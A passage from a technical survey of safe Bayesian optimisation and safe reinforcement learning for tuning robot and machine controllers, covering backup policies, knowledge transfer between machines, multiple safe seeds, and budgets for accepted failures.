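On the real arm, the learner tuned the stiffness in three directions. It measured the state 250 times a second and checked the switching rule 100 times a second. In one global trial, the policy drove the hand towards the wall until the rule triggered a backup policy, which moved the hand away. GoSafeOpt again found a better controller than the swarm version, and this controller followed the path more closely than the manufacturer's settings did. Its stiffness in two directions was 1.2, the highest value allowed, so an even better setting may lie outside the range.

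Sukhija and colleagues say they can't prove that the real arm has separate safe regions, so it is not a confirmed physical example of the problem, and the improvement may have another explanation. A global trial can also jump to a policy that SafeOpt would have reached only after many more trials. With only 50 trials per run, that shortcut helps even if the safe regions are connected.

These experiments used a modified version of the algorithm that switched to global trials after a fixed number of local ones, without waiting for local exploration to finish, and limited the total number of trials. Neither change affects safety, but the limit on trials removes the guarantee of finding the optimum. In a one-parameter example with two safe regions, the learner found the optimum faster with 5 local trials before each global phase than with 10. With just 1 local trial and 10 global ones, it got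 stuck at a bad policy, probably because it had too few backups after so little local exploration.

The safety theorem doesn't strictly cover the experiments either. The researchers fixed the confidence multiplier at 3 or 4, a practice that Fiedler and colleagues criticise in methods based on SafeOpt. They also used a simpler switching rule, which sorted stored states into those with a large margin and those with a small one, and gave each group its own distance limit. They set these limits through the kernel, not through L_x. With the squared-exponential kernel, their published settings correspond to 0.35 length scales for large-margin states and 0.46 for small-margin states. This is the wrong way round, since a smaller margin calls for a shorter distance. Two labels in the table of settings may be swapped, but as printed, the rule is less cautious than the text describes.

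### Later work with backup policies

In *Tuning Legged Locomotion Controllers via Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Widmer, Kang and colleagues (2023) used a model-free safe learning method to tune the control gains of a legged robot. The gains had to compensate for differences between the real robot and the simplified model used by its controller. The study extends the method to another machine, but it isn't an independent test because Sukhija and Krause worked on both this study and GoSafeOpt.

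Rabiee and Safari (2025), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, study methods in which the design of the backup controllers often makes the region where the learner may operate unnecessarily small. They enlarge this region by using reinforcement learning to train an additional backup policy. On an inverted pendulum, the learner explored more states than before, with no safety violations during training. A backup policy like this could also help with the delivery robot's problem, because it would cover states that no earlier trial had visited.

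Another line of work deals with accumulated cost. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) presents SOOPER, which starts with a cautious policy from a simulator or from old data and uses it as the backup throughout. Unlike GoSafeOpt, it learns a model of how the system moves. During an episode, it adds up the cost so far and forecasts the rest. It follows the new policy only while

cost so far + γ^t Q(s_t, u_t) < C.

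C is the limit on total cost, and γ discounts later costs as before. Q is a pessimistic forecast of the remaining cost if the learner takes the proposed action u_t in state s_t and then follows the backup policy. In the example with a wear limit of 10 units and no discounting, a learner that has used 4 units may continue if the forecast is 5 but must switch to the backup policy if it is 6. It would therefore switch before the backup policy's own wear could push the expected total over the limit.

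SOOPER keeps the forecast pessimistic by adding a penalty to the expected cost wherever its model is uncertain. The penalty shrinks as SOOPER collects data, so the new policy can stay in control for longer. SOOPER trains the new policy in episodes simulated with its model. A simulated episode ends when the rule would switch to the backup, and the policy then receives the lowest reward the backup might earn from that point. Training therefore favours policies that don't need the backup, provided they earn more. A bonus for uncertain states encourages exploration.

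The paper proves that the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode, with high probability, and that the average loss compared with the best policy that meets the limit tends to zero. An earlier method, SAILR, also has a guarantee that depends on interventions becoming rare, but the paper notes that SAILR has no formal conditions for when this happens.

SOOPER can guarantee global optimality because it limits expected cost. The backup policy chooses its actions partly at random, so every permitted action has some chance of occurring. This randomness probably plays the same role as mixing policies did for constrained Markov decision processes, since it lets the learner get information about unfamiliar behaviour at a small expected cost. A single episode may still exceed the limit, and the paper leaves guarantees for particular states as an open problem. The proof also needs a valid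 norm bound, known Lipschitz constants and a safe backup policy.

In the hardware test, SOOPER sent commands to a small race car 60 times a second. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them, and its backup policy came from a simulator. Over five runs, the final policy earned about twice as much reward as the backup policy, and the measured cost stayed within the limit throughout learning. Of four methods tested on five simulated tasks, only SOOPER stayed within the limit on all five. In these tasks, the backup policy came from a system with different dynamics. These versions of SOOPER estimated the model's uncertainty from how much a group of neural networks disagreed in their predictions. If all the networks make the same mistake, the cost forecast is too low and the learner switches to the backup policy too late.

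## Using information from outside the safe region

A backup policy protects a learner only in the states it covers. The delivery robot in the previous section never took the shorter route because its earlier trials had not produced a backup policy for that side of the building. But an engineer may have other information about that side, such as records from a similar robot, a second route known to be safe, a map, or a cautious policy prepared in a simulator.

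In the earlier example, the seed lies in [1, 3], the best policy is at 7, and safe trials cannot tell a world in which 7 is safe from one in which it isn't. Outside information has to rule out the second world. Suppose the engineer has measured a similar machine, the source, and knows that its safety values never differ from the new machine's by more than Δ. Then

g(a) ≥ g_source(a) − Δ,

and every policy with a source safety value of at least Δ is safe on the new machine. If the source behaves as in world 1 and Δ is 0.5, this certifies all policies from 5.5 to 8.5 before the first trial. The gap doesn't matter, because the rule compares the two machines at the same policy. However, Δ has to be valid at the distant policies, and close agreement in [1, 3] does not establish that.

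### Data from a related machine

Li, Duennbier and colleagues (2024), in *Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer*, replace the fixed limit Δ with a statistical model. They first prove that a Gaussian process trained on one machine can certify only policies near those already tried, however the trials are chosen. In their example, with ten measurements and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, no policy more than 0.56 units from the data can pass the safety test, but the second safe region is more than 0.7 units away.

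More data extend this distance only slowly. With a squared-exponential kernel of fixed length scale, their bound gives about 3.5 length scales for 10 measurements and 4.7 for 1,000.

Their remedy is a multi-task Gaussian process, which models both machines together. Each measurement carries a label for the machine it came from, and the kernel states how closely values on the two machines go together. In their main version, the new machine's safety function is the source's plus an independent difference:

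g(a) = g_source(a) + d(a).

The kernel between two measurements is k_s(a, a′), plus k_d(a, a′) if both come from the new machine. The usual formulas for the mean and variance then apply to the combined data.

Suppose the source data show that g_source(7) is 2, and the model gives d(7) a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3. With a multiplier of 2, the prediction for g(7) is 2 ± 0.6. The lower end is 1.4, so the learner can certify the policy. It can also certify the other policies from 5.6 to 8.4. Without the source data, the mean at 7 would be close to zero and the lower end would be well below zero. If the standard deviation of d were above 1, the learner could not certify any policy in the right region, even with the source data.

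So the result depends on the expected size of d under the model, which the learner estimates from policies it has tried on both machines. At the start, all of these policies lie in [1, 3]. If the new machine is in world 2, the two machines agree perfectly on [1, 3] but differ by 6 at a = 7. The learner would conclude that the machines are nearly identical, very confidently try the policy at 7, and fail.

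Li and colleagues consider what happens when the tasks are unrelated. If the kernel includes the single-machine model as a special case, the method may perform only as well as ordinary safe learning. Otherwise, the model may fit badly. This fallback helps only if the difference between the tasks shows up in the data the learner already has.

### Getting the correlation wrong

Other multi-task models describe the relation between two machines with a correlation ρ. If both functions have a prior standard deviation of 1 and the source function is known exactly, the prediction for an untested policy far from the target data is

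ρ g_source(a) ± 2√(1 − ρ²).

For a source value of 2, the lower end of the interval is 0.93 with ρ = 0.9 and −0.73 with ρ = 0.5. Overestimating the correlation can therefore lead to certifying a policy without good reason. Getting its sign wrong is worse, because with ρ = −0.9, a policy with a safety value of −2 on the source would pass the test on the new machine, again with a lower end of 0.93.

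*Pitfalls and Remedies for Multi-Task Bayesian Optimization* (2026) reports that correlations with the wrong sign occur in practice. Even a small constant offset between tasks can spoil the estimate if the model only standardises each data set beforehand. The paper recommends fitting each task's offset and scale as part of the model, and allowing only positive correlations. It also finds that re-testing source policies on the new task helps. But a safe learner can re-test only certified policies, so this helps mainly in the region it already knows.

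*Towards Safe Multi-Task Bayesian Optimization* (2023) widens the confidence intervals to allow for an unknown correlation ρ. Its analysis assumes that the functions come from a multi-task Gaussian process with a known prior over the correlations, and that the same correlations apply throughout the domain. The wider intervals account for a poor estimate of ρ, but the assumption of constant correlations fits poorly when two machines agree near the seed and differ elsewhere.

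### How many regions transfer reached

Li and colleagues tested their method on synthetic problems with separate safe regions. The learner had 100 to 250 source measurements, 10 or 20 safe starting measurements on the new task, and 50 or 100 further trials. The table gives the average number of safe regions in which the learner ran at least one trial.

| Method | Random functions, one parameter | Random functions, two parameters | Branin function, two parameters |
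|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer, source part fitted first | 1.79 | 2.77 | 2 |
| Transfer, both parts fitted together | 1.78 | 3.00 | 2 |
| Transfer, more flexible kernel | 1.78 | 2.68 | 2 |
| Meta-learned prior | 1.22 | 1.07 | 1 |
| No source data | 1 | 1.29 | 1 |

All three transfer methods regularly crossed gaps. The learner without source data also crossed them sometimes on the two-parameter random functions. The theorem allows this if a gap is narrow enough.

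Li and colleagues chose these problems to favour transfer, keeping only those in which every safe region of the new task had a safe counterpart in the source task. The table therefore shows that transfer works when the safe regions match in this way, but not how often it would cause a failure when they don't. Li and colleagues also aimed to learn an accurate model of the whole safe area, so they did not measure whether the learner found the best policy. The same certificate would work with SafeOpt's rule for choosing trials.

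The meta-learning method, which Rothfuss and co-workers introduced in 2022, uses data from earlier tasks to set the parameters of a Gaussian process, then keeps them fixed. Meta-learning usually draws on several earlier tasks to separate what they share from what is specific to each. Li and colleagues gave it only one, and suggest this may be why it rarely reached a second region. They also changed its rule for choosing trials to suit their modelling task. Their result is weak evidence against meta-learned priors in general, but it shows that source data isn't enough if the method doesn't carry over which policies were safe.

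The safety test in these experiments allows each certified policy up to a 2.3% chance of being unsafe. If every trial independently carried that full risk, 90% of runs with 100 trials would include at least one failure. The transfer methods certified unsafe policies at a low rate, generally similar to that of the learner without source data, but a low rate does not guarantee that a whole run will be safe.

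Two further tests used recorded engine data. In the first, the source and target data came from one engine prototype under different conditions, and the learner had to model roughness or temperature without letting the temperature get too high. About 53% of the settings were safe. Transfer covered the safe area in fewer trials, but the learner without source data also covered it eventually, so Li and colleagues suspect that the safe area had no clearly separate regions. In the second test, the data came from two different engines, and the model had 13 inputs. Transfer with the simpler kernel again explored faster, while the more flexible kernel gave overconfident safety predictions until the learner refitted it after 100 trials.

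The engine tests are therefore evidence that transfer reduces the number of trials needed on real data. They don't show that transfer can cross a gap between safe regions on a real machine, and no engine was at risk because the learner chose from existing recordings.

Transfer also takes more computation. On the second engine task, one round of fitting took about 4,400 seconds with the flexible kernel and 503 with the simpler one. Fitting the source part first and storing its share of the calculation reduced the time to 19 seconds, compared with 10 without source data.

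### Starting from several safe seeds

If an engineer knows a safe policy in each region, SafeOpt can expand from each of these seeds separately, as it would from a second seed at 6 in the example. The engineer then doesn't need a model that relates two machines. SafeOpt can find the best policy this way only if one of the seeds lies in the same region as that policy.

Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez (2022), in *Are Evolutionary Algorithms Safe Optimizers?*, varied where the seeds lay. Their main test function has two parameters, each between −5 and 5, and four peaks at the corners of a square. The bottom-left peak is the highest, at about 78. The top-left and bottom-right peaks reach 64, and the top-right peak reaches 50. A policy was unsafe if its value fell below a threshold. When the threshold was the 65th percentile of all values, the three higher peaks shared one safe region and the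 lowest peak had its own. When it was the 75th percentile, each peak had its own.

They compared six methods over 20 runs of 100 trials:

- SafeOpt and Safe-UCB, which certify policies with a Lipschitz constant.
- Modified versions of both, which use the Gaussian process's own lower bound.
- An evolutionary algorithm, which keeps a group of good policies and creates new ones by combining and randomly changing them. It ignored safety.
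- The same evolutionary algorithm with "violation avoidance", which rejects a new policy if the closest policy tried so far was unsafe.

No seed lay near the highest peak. The table shows which methods found policies better than the peaks near which they started.

| Location of the seeds | Three higher peaks connected | All peaks separate |
|---|---|---|
| Near the lowest peak | None | None |
| Near one of the middle peaks | Modified Safe-UCB | None |
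| Near both middle peaks, ten seeds | Modified Safe-UCB and both evolutionary methods | Both evolutionary methods |

Modified Safe-UCB ran many unsafe trials when it succeeded, and about as many when all the peaks were separate and it failed. The evolutionary methods ran more unsafe trials than the Gaussian process methods other than Modified Safe-UCB.

In the bottom row, seeds in two regions probably lead the learner safely to a third because the way the evolutionary algorithm combines policies suits this test function. The algorithm copies each parameter from one of two policies, so a policy near the top-left peak, at (−2.9, 2.7), and one near the bottom-right peak, at (2.7, −2.9), can produce one at (−2.9, −2.9), almost exactly the highest peak. This works because the test function is a sum of separate terms for the two parameters. If the function were rotated by 45 degrees, combining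 these two peaks would mostly return the same two peaks.

Violation avoidance does not show that the new policy is safe either. The closest seed is more than 5 units away, over half the width of the search range, and a Lipschitz constant would rarely be enough to certify a policy as safe at that distance.

When Kim and colleagues ended each run at its first unsafe trial, violation avoidance did far worse on this function with all peaks separate, because its first failure usually came early. The modified versions of SafeOpt and Safe-UCB then did best, although modified SafeOpt tends to settle on a local peak. The original versions hardly moved from their seeds because their Lipschitz constant had to cover the steepest slope in the whole domain, about 237 per unit at one corner. With that constant, they can certify only policies within about 0.1 units of a seed that is 25 above the threshold.

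Extra seeds therefore have to be in the right regions, because ten seeds in one region give no more access to other regions than one seed does. The engineer also has to be sure that every seed is safe. If each of ten seeds has an independent 1% chance of being unsafe, the chance that at least one is unsafe is nearly 10%.

### A learned model of how the machine moves

SafeOpt compares policies by their parameters, which can be misleading. For example, swapping two hidden units in a neural network, together with their connections, gives a distant set of parameters but exactly the same behaviour. A model of the machine's movements can show that the two policies are equally safe.

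As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ACTSAFE*, present a method that learns how each state and action lead to the next state. Like the average-cost methods discussed earlier, it has to keep the expected total cost of every episode within a limit C. From its data, the learner forms a set of plausible models, which with high probability includes the true one. It can then certify any policy a for which

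the highest expected cost of a under any plausible model ≤ C.

Suppose a cart has moved back and forth in the left half of a track under one policy and in the right half under another. A third policy that crosses the whole track is new, but every step combines a familiar position and speed with a familiar push. The model can predict each step, so the learner may be able to certify the policy without trying any policies in between.

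The method assumes that the learner already knows the cost of each state and action. The delivery robot, for example, would have a map of the obstacles and learn only how it drives. If the engineer also knows that the floor is the same everywhere, the robot could use trials on the left of the building to predict how it will move on the right. Without these two pieces of outside information, the robot would have no data about the states on the right, and its model would remain too uncertain there.

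The optimality theorem for ActSafe is more restrictive than this certificate suggests. It uses a distance D(a, a′) between two policies, based on how much their actions differ in the states that a′ visits. For an episode of T steps,

D(a, a′) = E Σ_t [min(L_c Δ_t, 2c_max) + T c_max min(L_f Δ_t/σ, 1)].

Here Δ_t is the difference between the two actions at step t, c_max is the highest cost of a step, σ is the standard deviation of the noise in the machine's movements, and L_c and L_f are Lipschitz constants for the cost and the movements. A safe policy a′ with expected cost c(a′) brings a within reach if

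c(a′) + D(a, a′) ≤ C − ε.

Applying this rule H times, starting from the safe seed, gives a reachable set. The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every episode meets the expected-cost limit and, after enough episodes, the learner finds a policy within ε of the best one in that set.

The distance between the two networks with swapped units is zero, so this is an improvement on comparing parameters. But the chain of safe policies still has to exist. Small changes of action can't turn a policy that passes a building on the left into one that passes it on the right without some policy in between driving the robot into the wall.

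The steps are also short. With T = 10, σ = 0.1, and c_max and both Lipschitz constants equal to 1, a difference of just 0.001 in every action gives a distance of 1.01, so the cost of a′ must be more than 1.01 below its limit. The bound on the number of episodes contains T⁶, so doubling the episode length multiplies that factor by 64.

In practice, ActSafe drops this distance rule and certifies policies directly from the plausible models. A policy can be safe under every plausible model and still be far from every certified policy, so the definitions don't support the paper's description of the resulting set as a conservative part of the original one. The direct test still guarantees safety if the true model is among the plausible ones, and it may reach policies that the optimality theorem doesn't cover.

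With Gaussian process models, ActSafe explored a simulated pendulum and a simulated cart with a pole for ten episodes each without any safety violations. A version that planned with the model's average predictions and ignored their uncertainty was unsafe, though it ended with a higher reward.

For tasks with camera images, As and colleagues used a group of neural networks as the model. A randomly initialised network contains no information about safety, so they let every method collect data for 200,000 steps before the safety requirement applied. These steps made up less than 5% of all the data and represent a supervised setting in which mistakes do little harm. After them, ActSafe broke the safety limit much less than its competitors. In three harder tasks, with rewards only near the goal, it also did far better than a version that explored only for reward, and it exceeded the limit once.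 These results support using a model to explore, but the exploration depended on outside information from the first 200,000 steps.

### A cautious policy from a simulator or old data

SOOPER, the method from *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, switches to a backup policy when the predicted cost gets too high. This policy is also outside information, because it has to work in states that no real trial has visited.

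The engineer can prepare this backup in a simulator if they know the most that each simulated step can differ from the real one. The backup then has to meet the safety limit for every version of the machine that differs from the simulator by no more than that amount. Or they can train the backup on recorded data and penalise it for entering states that the recordings don't cover.

SOOPER's optimality guarantee isn't restricted to what the seed can reach. With high probability, the total regret over N episodes is at most about

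Γ^(7/2) √N,

where Γ is the most information that the trials could provide about the machine's movements. The average loss per episode tends to zero if Γ grows more slowly than N^(1/7), leaving out logarithms. SOOPER would then approach the global safe optimum, in the sense of the best policy that meets the average limit.

The backup policy's expected future cost must be no higher than the optimal policy's from every state; being safe from the usual starting state is not enough. Once the model is accurate, the learner then estimates that switching to the backup is no more dangerous than continuing with the optimal policy, so it rarely has to interrupt the optimal policy. For the delivery robot, the backup must already be able to drive safely on the right-hand route, although it need not choose that route.

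Suppose instead that the backup always brakes hard, and the best route crosses a patch of ice. Steering gently across the ice has an expected cost of 0.01, but braking on it has an expected cost of 0.3. If the limit is 0.1, a learner with an accurate model will switch to the backup before it reaches the ice, so it stays safe but never uses the best route.

The proof also assumes that the noise is normally distributed, and that the optimal policy chooses its actions partly at random and stays strictly below the cost limit.

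Even then, the result seems to need a further condition, because the switching rule uses the cost incurred so far in the current episode, while the optimal policy has to meet the limit only on average. Suppose the limit is 0.6, and the optimal policy has a cost of 5 in one episode out of ten and no cost in the others. Its average cost of 0.5 is within the limit, but the rule switches to the backup after every cost of 5, even if the model is perfect. If the backup then earns less, the learner keeps losing the difference. The guarantee is more plausible when costs vary little between episodes.

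Besides the race car, *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* reports a simulated navigation test in which the backup was learned entirely from two million recorded steps. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit and outperformed the other methods. It also learned to swing up a pole from camera images, starting from a policy trained with different dynamics, and came close to the best possible performance without breaking the limit. These tests show that an imperfect backup can be good enough for large improvements, but not that it met the theorem's condition in every state.

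### What safe trials can check

A safe learner can sometimes discover that its outside information is wrong. If the source and the new machine differ by 1 in the seed's region, a limit of Δ = 0.5 can't be right. If the real car slides further on a familiar corner than the simulator's range of error allows, the engineer has to widen that range.

Agreement is much weaker evidence. Trials in [1, 3] can't confirm that two machines also agree at 7, or that an extra seed at 6 is safe. Trials on dry ground can't confirm that a model's norm bound holds on ice, or that the backup would work there. All these methods depend on such assumptions for safety, and testing the assumptions directly would mean trying the policies or visiting the states in question.

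Tests on other machines can provide better evidence. Suppose an engineer has run the policy at 7 on earlier machines and it was safe on all of them. If the new machine is like a random draw from the same population, 59 successes give 95% confidence that the policy is unsafe on at most 5% of machines, and 299 successes lower that limit to 1%. This evidence does not help if the new machine is a different design. It also wasn't available the first time anyone ran the policy at 7 on a real machine.

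## Accepting a limited number of failures

Someone has to run the policy at 7 first, and sometimes it makes sense to try it. *Excursion Search for Constrained Bayesian Optimization under a Limited Budget of Failures* (Marco, von Rohr and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an industrial drill. A few settings may break a drill bit, but the search may also find a way to drill faster. An engineer who can afford the drill bits can let the learner jump across the gap, but has to decide how many failures to accept and when the risk is worth taking.

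### Expected improvement with constraints

Expected improvement with constraints (EIC), the rule that already served as a comparison in the arm and pendulum experiments, chooses the policy with the highest value of

EIC(a) = EI(a) · P(g(a) ≥ 0).

The first factor is the expected improvement. If f⁺ is the best performance among the safe policies tried so far, and the Gaussian process predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for f(a), then

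EI(a) = (μ − f⁺) Φ(z) + σ φ(z), with z = (μ − f⁺)/σ,

where Φ and φ are the standard normal distribution function and density. The second factor is the probability that the policy is safe, according to a second Gaussian process for g. *Two-step Lookahead Bayesian Optimization with Inequality Constraints* (2021) derives the product by assuming that f and g are independent. According to *Predictive Entropy Search for Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Constraints* (2015), Schonlau and co-workers proposed the rule in 1998, and several groups developed it again independently in 2013 and 2014.

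A low probability of safety lowers a policy's score but never excludes the policy. Suppose a learner in the two-region example has explored the left region well. Its best policy, at 2.5, has a predicted performance of 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.05 and is almost certainly safe, so its score is 0.020. Far from the data, both models return to their starting assumptions, say a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The policy at 7 then has an expected improvement of 0.169 and a 50% probability of being safe, which gives it a score of 0.084. Because this score is higher, the learner leaves the left region.

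A more pessimistic safety model only delays the jump to 7. If the model starts from a mean of −2, the policy at 7 has a 2.3% chance of being safe and a score of 0.004. The learner stays on the left until more trials have reduced the standard deviation at 2.5 to about 0.01, and then it jumps.

The formula gives the unsafe policy at 9.5 nearly the same score as the policy at 7, so it does not single out 7. Each failure lowers the predicted safety of similar policies, but the formula does not include the number of failures, so the learner's tolerance for risk is the same after ten failures as after none.

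A related method, CONFIG, tries policies that could still be safe based on the upper end of their confidence interval. According to *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024), CONFIG guarantees global optimality, which SafeOpt's pessimistic rule cannot do.

### Learning from a crash

EIC needs a measurement of g even when a trial fails, but a robot that falls over may return no useful data. The usual remedy is to record a fixed penalty for each crash. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* warns that choosing this penalty takes expert knowledge, because an abrupt jump between crashes and successes is hard to model with a Gaussian process.

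Marco, Baumann and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Learning with Crash Constraints*, avoid the penalty. They tuned four control gains of a jumping quadruped whose motors shut down if they drew too much current. Let I(a) be the sum of the motors' peak currents under policy a, and c the unknown limit, so that g(a) = c − I(a). A successful jump gives a measurement of I(a) and shows that c is higher. A crash shows only that I(a) is above c. Their model combines both kinds of evidence and estimates c along with its other settings. The learner then applies the EIC formula, and the model of jump height ignores the crashes.

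In 50 trials on the real robot, the learner found a jump of 0.78 m, up from 0.65 m with manual tuning in earlier work. Marco and colleagues report ten crashes in one corner of the parameter range. The best jump drew about 104 amperes, close to the estimated limit of 112, so a learner that kept well away from the crashes might have missed it. This single run shows the value of searching near an edge, but it doesn't show that the learner crossed a gap.

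The simulated tests did include many separate safe areas. With two parameters, SafeOpt had no failures but never left the safe area where it started. The new method failed in about 21% of its trials. PIBU, which expands from its starting point, failed in only 4% but missed better areas elsewhere.

*Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (2026) applies a similar idea to tuning by human preference, where a person compares two controllers at a time. Its algorithm records every crashed controller as worse than every controller that has not crashed.

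### A fixed number of failures

Neither EIC nor the quadruped method limits the number of failures in advance. The excursion-search method, XsF, starts with a budget of B failures and T trials and adjusts how cautiously it searches based on how many of each remain.

It scores a policy by how likely the objective is to cross, near that policy, the level that the model estimates for the best performance, and by how steep the crossing would be. The budget enters through ρ_t, the probability of safety required of the next trial. With z_t = Φ⁻¹(ρ_t), the update after each trial is

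z_{t+1} = z_t + (z_safe − z_t) e_t/B_t + (z_risk − z_t) B_t/(2T_t).

Here e_t is 1 if the trial failed and 0 otherwise, and B_t and T_t are the numbers of allowed failures and trials left. The targets z_safe and z_risk correspond to probabilities of 99% and 1%. A failure raises the requirement, especially when few allowed failures remain. Otherwise the requirement falls gradually, and it falls faster if the learner has many allowed failures left for the remaining trials.

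Suppose the requirement is 10%. A failure raises it only to 18% if 9 more failures are allowed over the remaining 99 trials, but to 99% if 1 more is allowed over the remaining 50.

While ρ_t is above one half, the learner considers only policies that meet the requirement. When ρ_t is below one half, the learner multiplies each policy's score by its probability of safety, as EIC does, and may jump to a new region. In the second case above, if no further failure occurs, ρ_t drops below one half again with about 12 trials left. The learner may then use its last permitted failure with few trials left to benefit from a discovery.

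Marco and colleagues tested XsF with a budget of 10 failures and 100 trials on two functions with several safe areas, repeating each test 50 times. On the six-parameter function, the best safe policy XsF found fell short of the optimum by 0.09 on average, compared with 0.33 for EIC and 0.14 for PESC, an entropy-based method. XsF's lead over PESC is small given how much the runs varied. EIC and PESC also had no information about the budget, and their runs ended when it ran out.

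On the ten-parameter function, XsF completed 28 safe trials out of a possible 100. If it stayed within its failure budget, most runs must have ended early. XsF requires a 99% probability of safety once the failure budget is used up, but this probability is the model's estimate, so staying within the budget is not guaranteed. In a simulated cart-pole task with 15 permitted failures, XsF found a better controller than both competitors.

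### Budgets for severity and for rates

A count treats a slight violation and a destructive one alike. Xu, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *VABO*, instead give each violation a cost that grows with its size, such as its square, and set a budget for the total. The learner chooses the policy with the highest EIC among those that satisfy

P(cost of a ≤ share of the remaining budget) ≥ 1 − ε_t.

VABO tuned a simulated cooling system in which the refrigerant leaving the compressor had to stay below 331 K. A violation budget of 10 allowed ten violations of 1 K, or a single one of about 3.2 K. After 20 steps, VABO had cut power use by about 9% from its best starting point. Ordinary constrained optimisation improved slightly more slowly and exceeded the same budget more than tenfold. Even with a budget of zero, VABO found better settings faster than a safe method, so much of the gain came from not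 using trials just to expand the safe set.

Such a budget permits a jump only if it is large enough to cover a bad outcome. Suppose the learner has 20 trials, accepts a 5% chance of exceeding its budget, and may spend the whole budget on one trial. To try a distant policy with a predicted safety value of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, it needs a budget of at least 7.8. In world 2, the policy at 7 has a safety value of −4 and would use 16. The guarantee fails there because the model's prediction for the distant policy was wrong.

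*Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, da Silva and Jensen, 2026) limits the share of trials that fail. In its example, a clinical trial of a blood-pressure drug, the new treatment may do worse than standard care by more than a set tolerance for up to 1% of patients, or ten patients out of 1,000.

The learner keeps a running score that rises with each failure and otherwise slowly falls, and uses it to set the confidence multiplier. When the score reaches 1, the multiplier becomes infinite and the learner can use only the safe seed. When the score is zero or less, the multiplier is zero, and the learner accepts any policy whose predicted safety value is at least zero, even if the chance of failure is close to one half. Because nobody can observe how the same patient would have done under standard care, Avery and colleagues estimate an upper bound for that outcome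 from earlier data. They tested the method on a chemical-reaction simulator and a set of film ratings, not on patients.

Other methods penalise risk in the objective. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) limits a controller's average overshoot. Tightening the limit from 2 cm to 0.5 cm raised the weight on overshoot in its objective from 0.11 to 6.04, and the lowest achievable loss from 0.116 to 0.292. Like the average-cost limits discussed earlier, this approach suits harm that adds up gradually.

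### When a gamble pays

The two-region example shows what a budget should depend on. Suppose the engineer knows that the policy at 7 performs at 1.0 but not whether it is safe. Let q be the probability that the right region is safe, N the number of trials left, and C the cost of one failure, in units of performance. If the policy is safe, the learner gains 0.4 in each remaining trial. If it isn't, the learner pays C once and returns to the left region. Trying it pays if

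0.4qN > (1 − q)C.

With q = 0.3 and N = 100, the left side is 12, so C must be below about 17. The table gives the lowest q at which the trial is worthwhile.

| Cost of one failure, C | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2.4% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 71% | 20% | 2.4% |
| 100 | 96% | 71% | 20% |

N should count every later use of the policy as well as the tuning trials. A factory that will run a controller a million times can justify an expensive failure. Risking a failure is also worth more at the start than near the end, whereas XsF can take risks late.

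If the engineer doesn't know where the right region would be, the same reasoning gives a limit on the number of failures. In world 1, half of the policies outside [1, 3] are safe, while in world 2 none are. One failed random trial outside [1, 3] lowers q from 0.30 to 0.18, and a second lowers it to 0.10. With N = 100, the learner should stop after one failure if C = 5, and after four if C = 1. This calculation ignores the trials needed to find the best policy once the learner reaches the right region.

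The decision depends on q, and trials in [1, 3] cannot change q because they give the same data in both worlds. The engineer has to get q from the kind of outside information described in the previous section.

A Gaussian process still gives a value for q. If the standard deviation far from the data is 1, a starting mean of −1 for g gives q = 0.16, a mean of 0 gives 0.5, and a mean of 1 gives 0.84. For N = 100, the highest acceptable C is then about 7.5, 40 and 210 respectively. An engineer who leaves the mean at its default of zero is therefore making a decision about risk, perhaps without noticing.

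### When a failure cannot be undone

The calculation assumes that the learner can continue after a failure. If the failure wrecks the only machine, the learner also loses the 0.6 per trial that it could have earned in the left region. Writing D for any further damage, the condition becomes

0.4qN > (1 − q)(0.6N + D).

Even if D = 0, q has to be above 0.6, however large N is. More trials no longer make the gamble attractive, because a failure now prevents the later gains that would have justified it. If N = 100 and D = 1,000, q has to be above 0.96. If D has no limit, q has to be 1.

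Liaw and Plaut make this point about optimistic exploration in general, which relies on later gains to make up for early mistakes. For the model described earlier, they prove that any learner that always acts in the first round can have an infinite expected loss from that round alone if very unfamiliar inputs are common enough to make the average distance from the origin infinite.

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the learner asks a mentor instead of taking the gamble. Its average loss and the share of rounds in which it asks both tend to zero. In the example, a mentor who knew whether the policy at 7 was safe would provide the information missing from the safe trials.

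### Why δ is not a failure budget

The strict guarantee also allows failures, since δ is above zero, but only those caused by a wrong confidence interval. *Optimal Parameter Adaptation for Safety-Critical Control via Safe Barrier Bayesian Optimization* (2025) uses δ in the same way, as the confidence level for a pessimistic estimate of each constraint.

In 100 runs with δ = 0.05, about five on average may contain failures, and the guarantee does not limit how many failures those five contain. With a budget of one failure per run, all 100 runs may contain a failure, but none may contain two. A learner with that budget can try the policy at 7 on purpose, whereas δ = 0.05 allows the trial only if, before its result is known, the safety guarantee has at least a 95% probability of holding.

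It could try to get round this by choosing at random. If it ran the policy at 7 in 5% of runs and stayed on the left in the rest, it would formally meet the guarantee, provided nothing else could go wrong. With 100 trials per run, its average gain in world 1 would be 2, compared with 40 for a learner that always tried the policy. Errors in its confidence intervals would also count towards the 5%, so it would have to widen the intervals.

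VABO uses both quantities. Its budget states how much violation the engineer accepts, and its δ limits the chance of exceeding that budget.

### Are a few failures acceptable?

Xu and colleagues and the excursion-search paper argue that it is sensible to accept a few minor failures in exchange for a global search. Both point out that safe methods may settle for a local optimum when a better region could have been reached with little harm. Safe methods don't always prevent failures either, as the tests of SafeOpt with wrong settings showed. If failures are going to happen anyway, there is a case for planning them where the engineer will learn the most.

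*Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) takes the stricter view that, in vehicles, the learner should not try certain controller settings even once. The break-even rule supports this when C is very large or unknown. A learner that jumps to an unfamiliar region has little information about how badly a trial there could go. The policy at 3.1 misses the safety limit by 0.1, while the policy at 7 in world 2 misses it by 4. An engineer who sets a budget from the mild failures near an edge may badly misjudge the first distant one.

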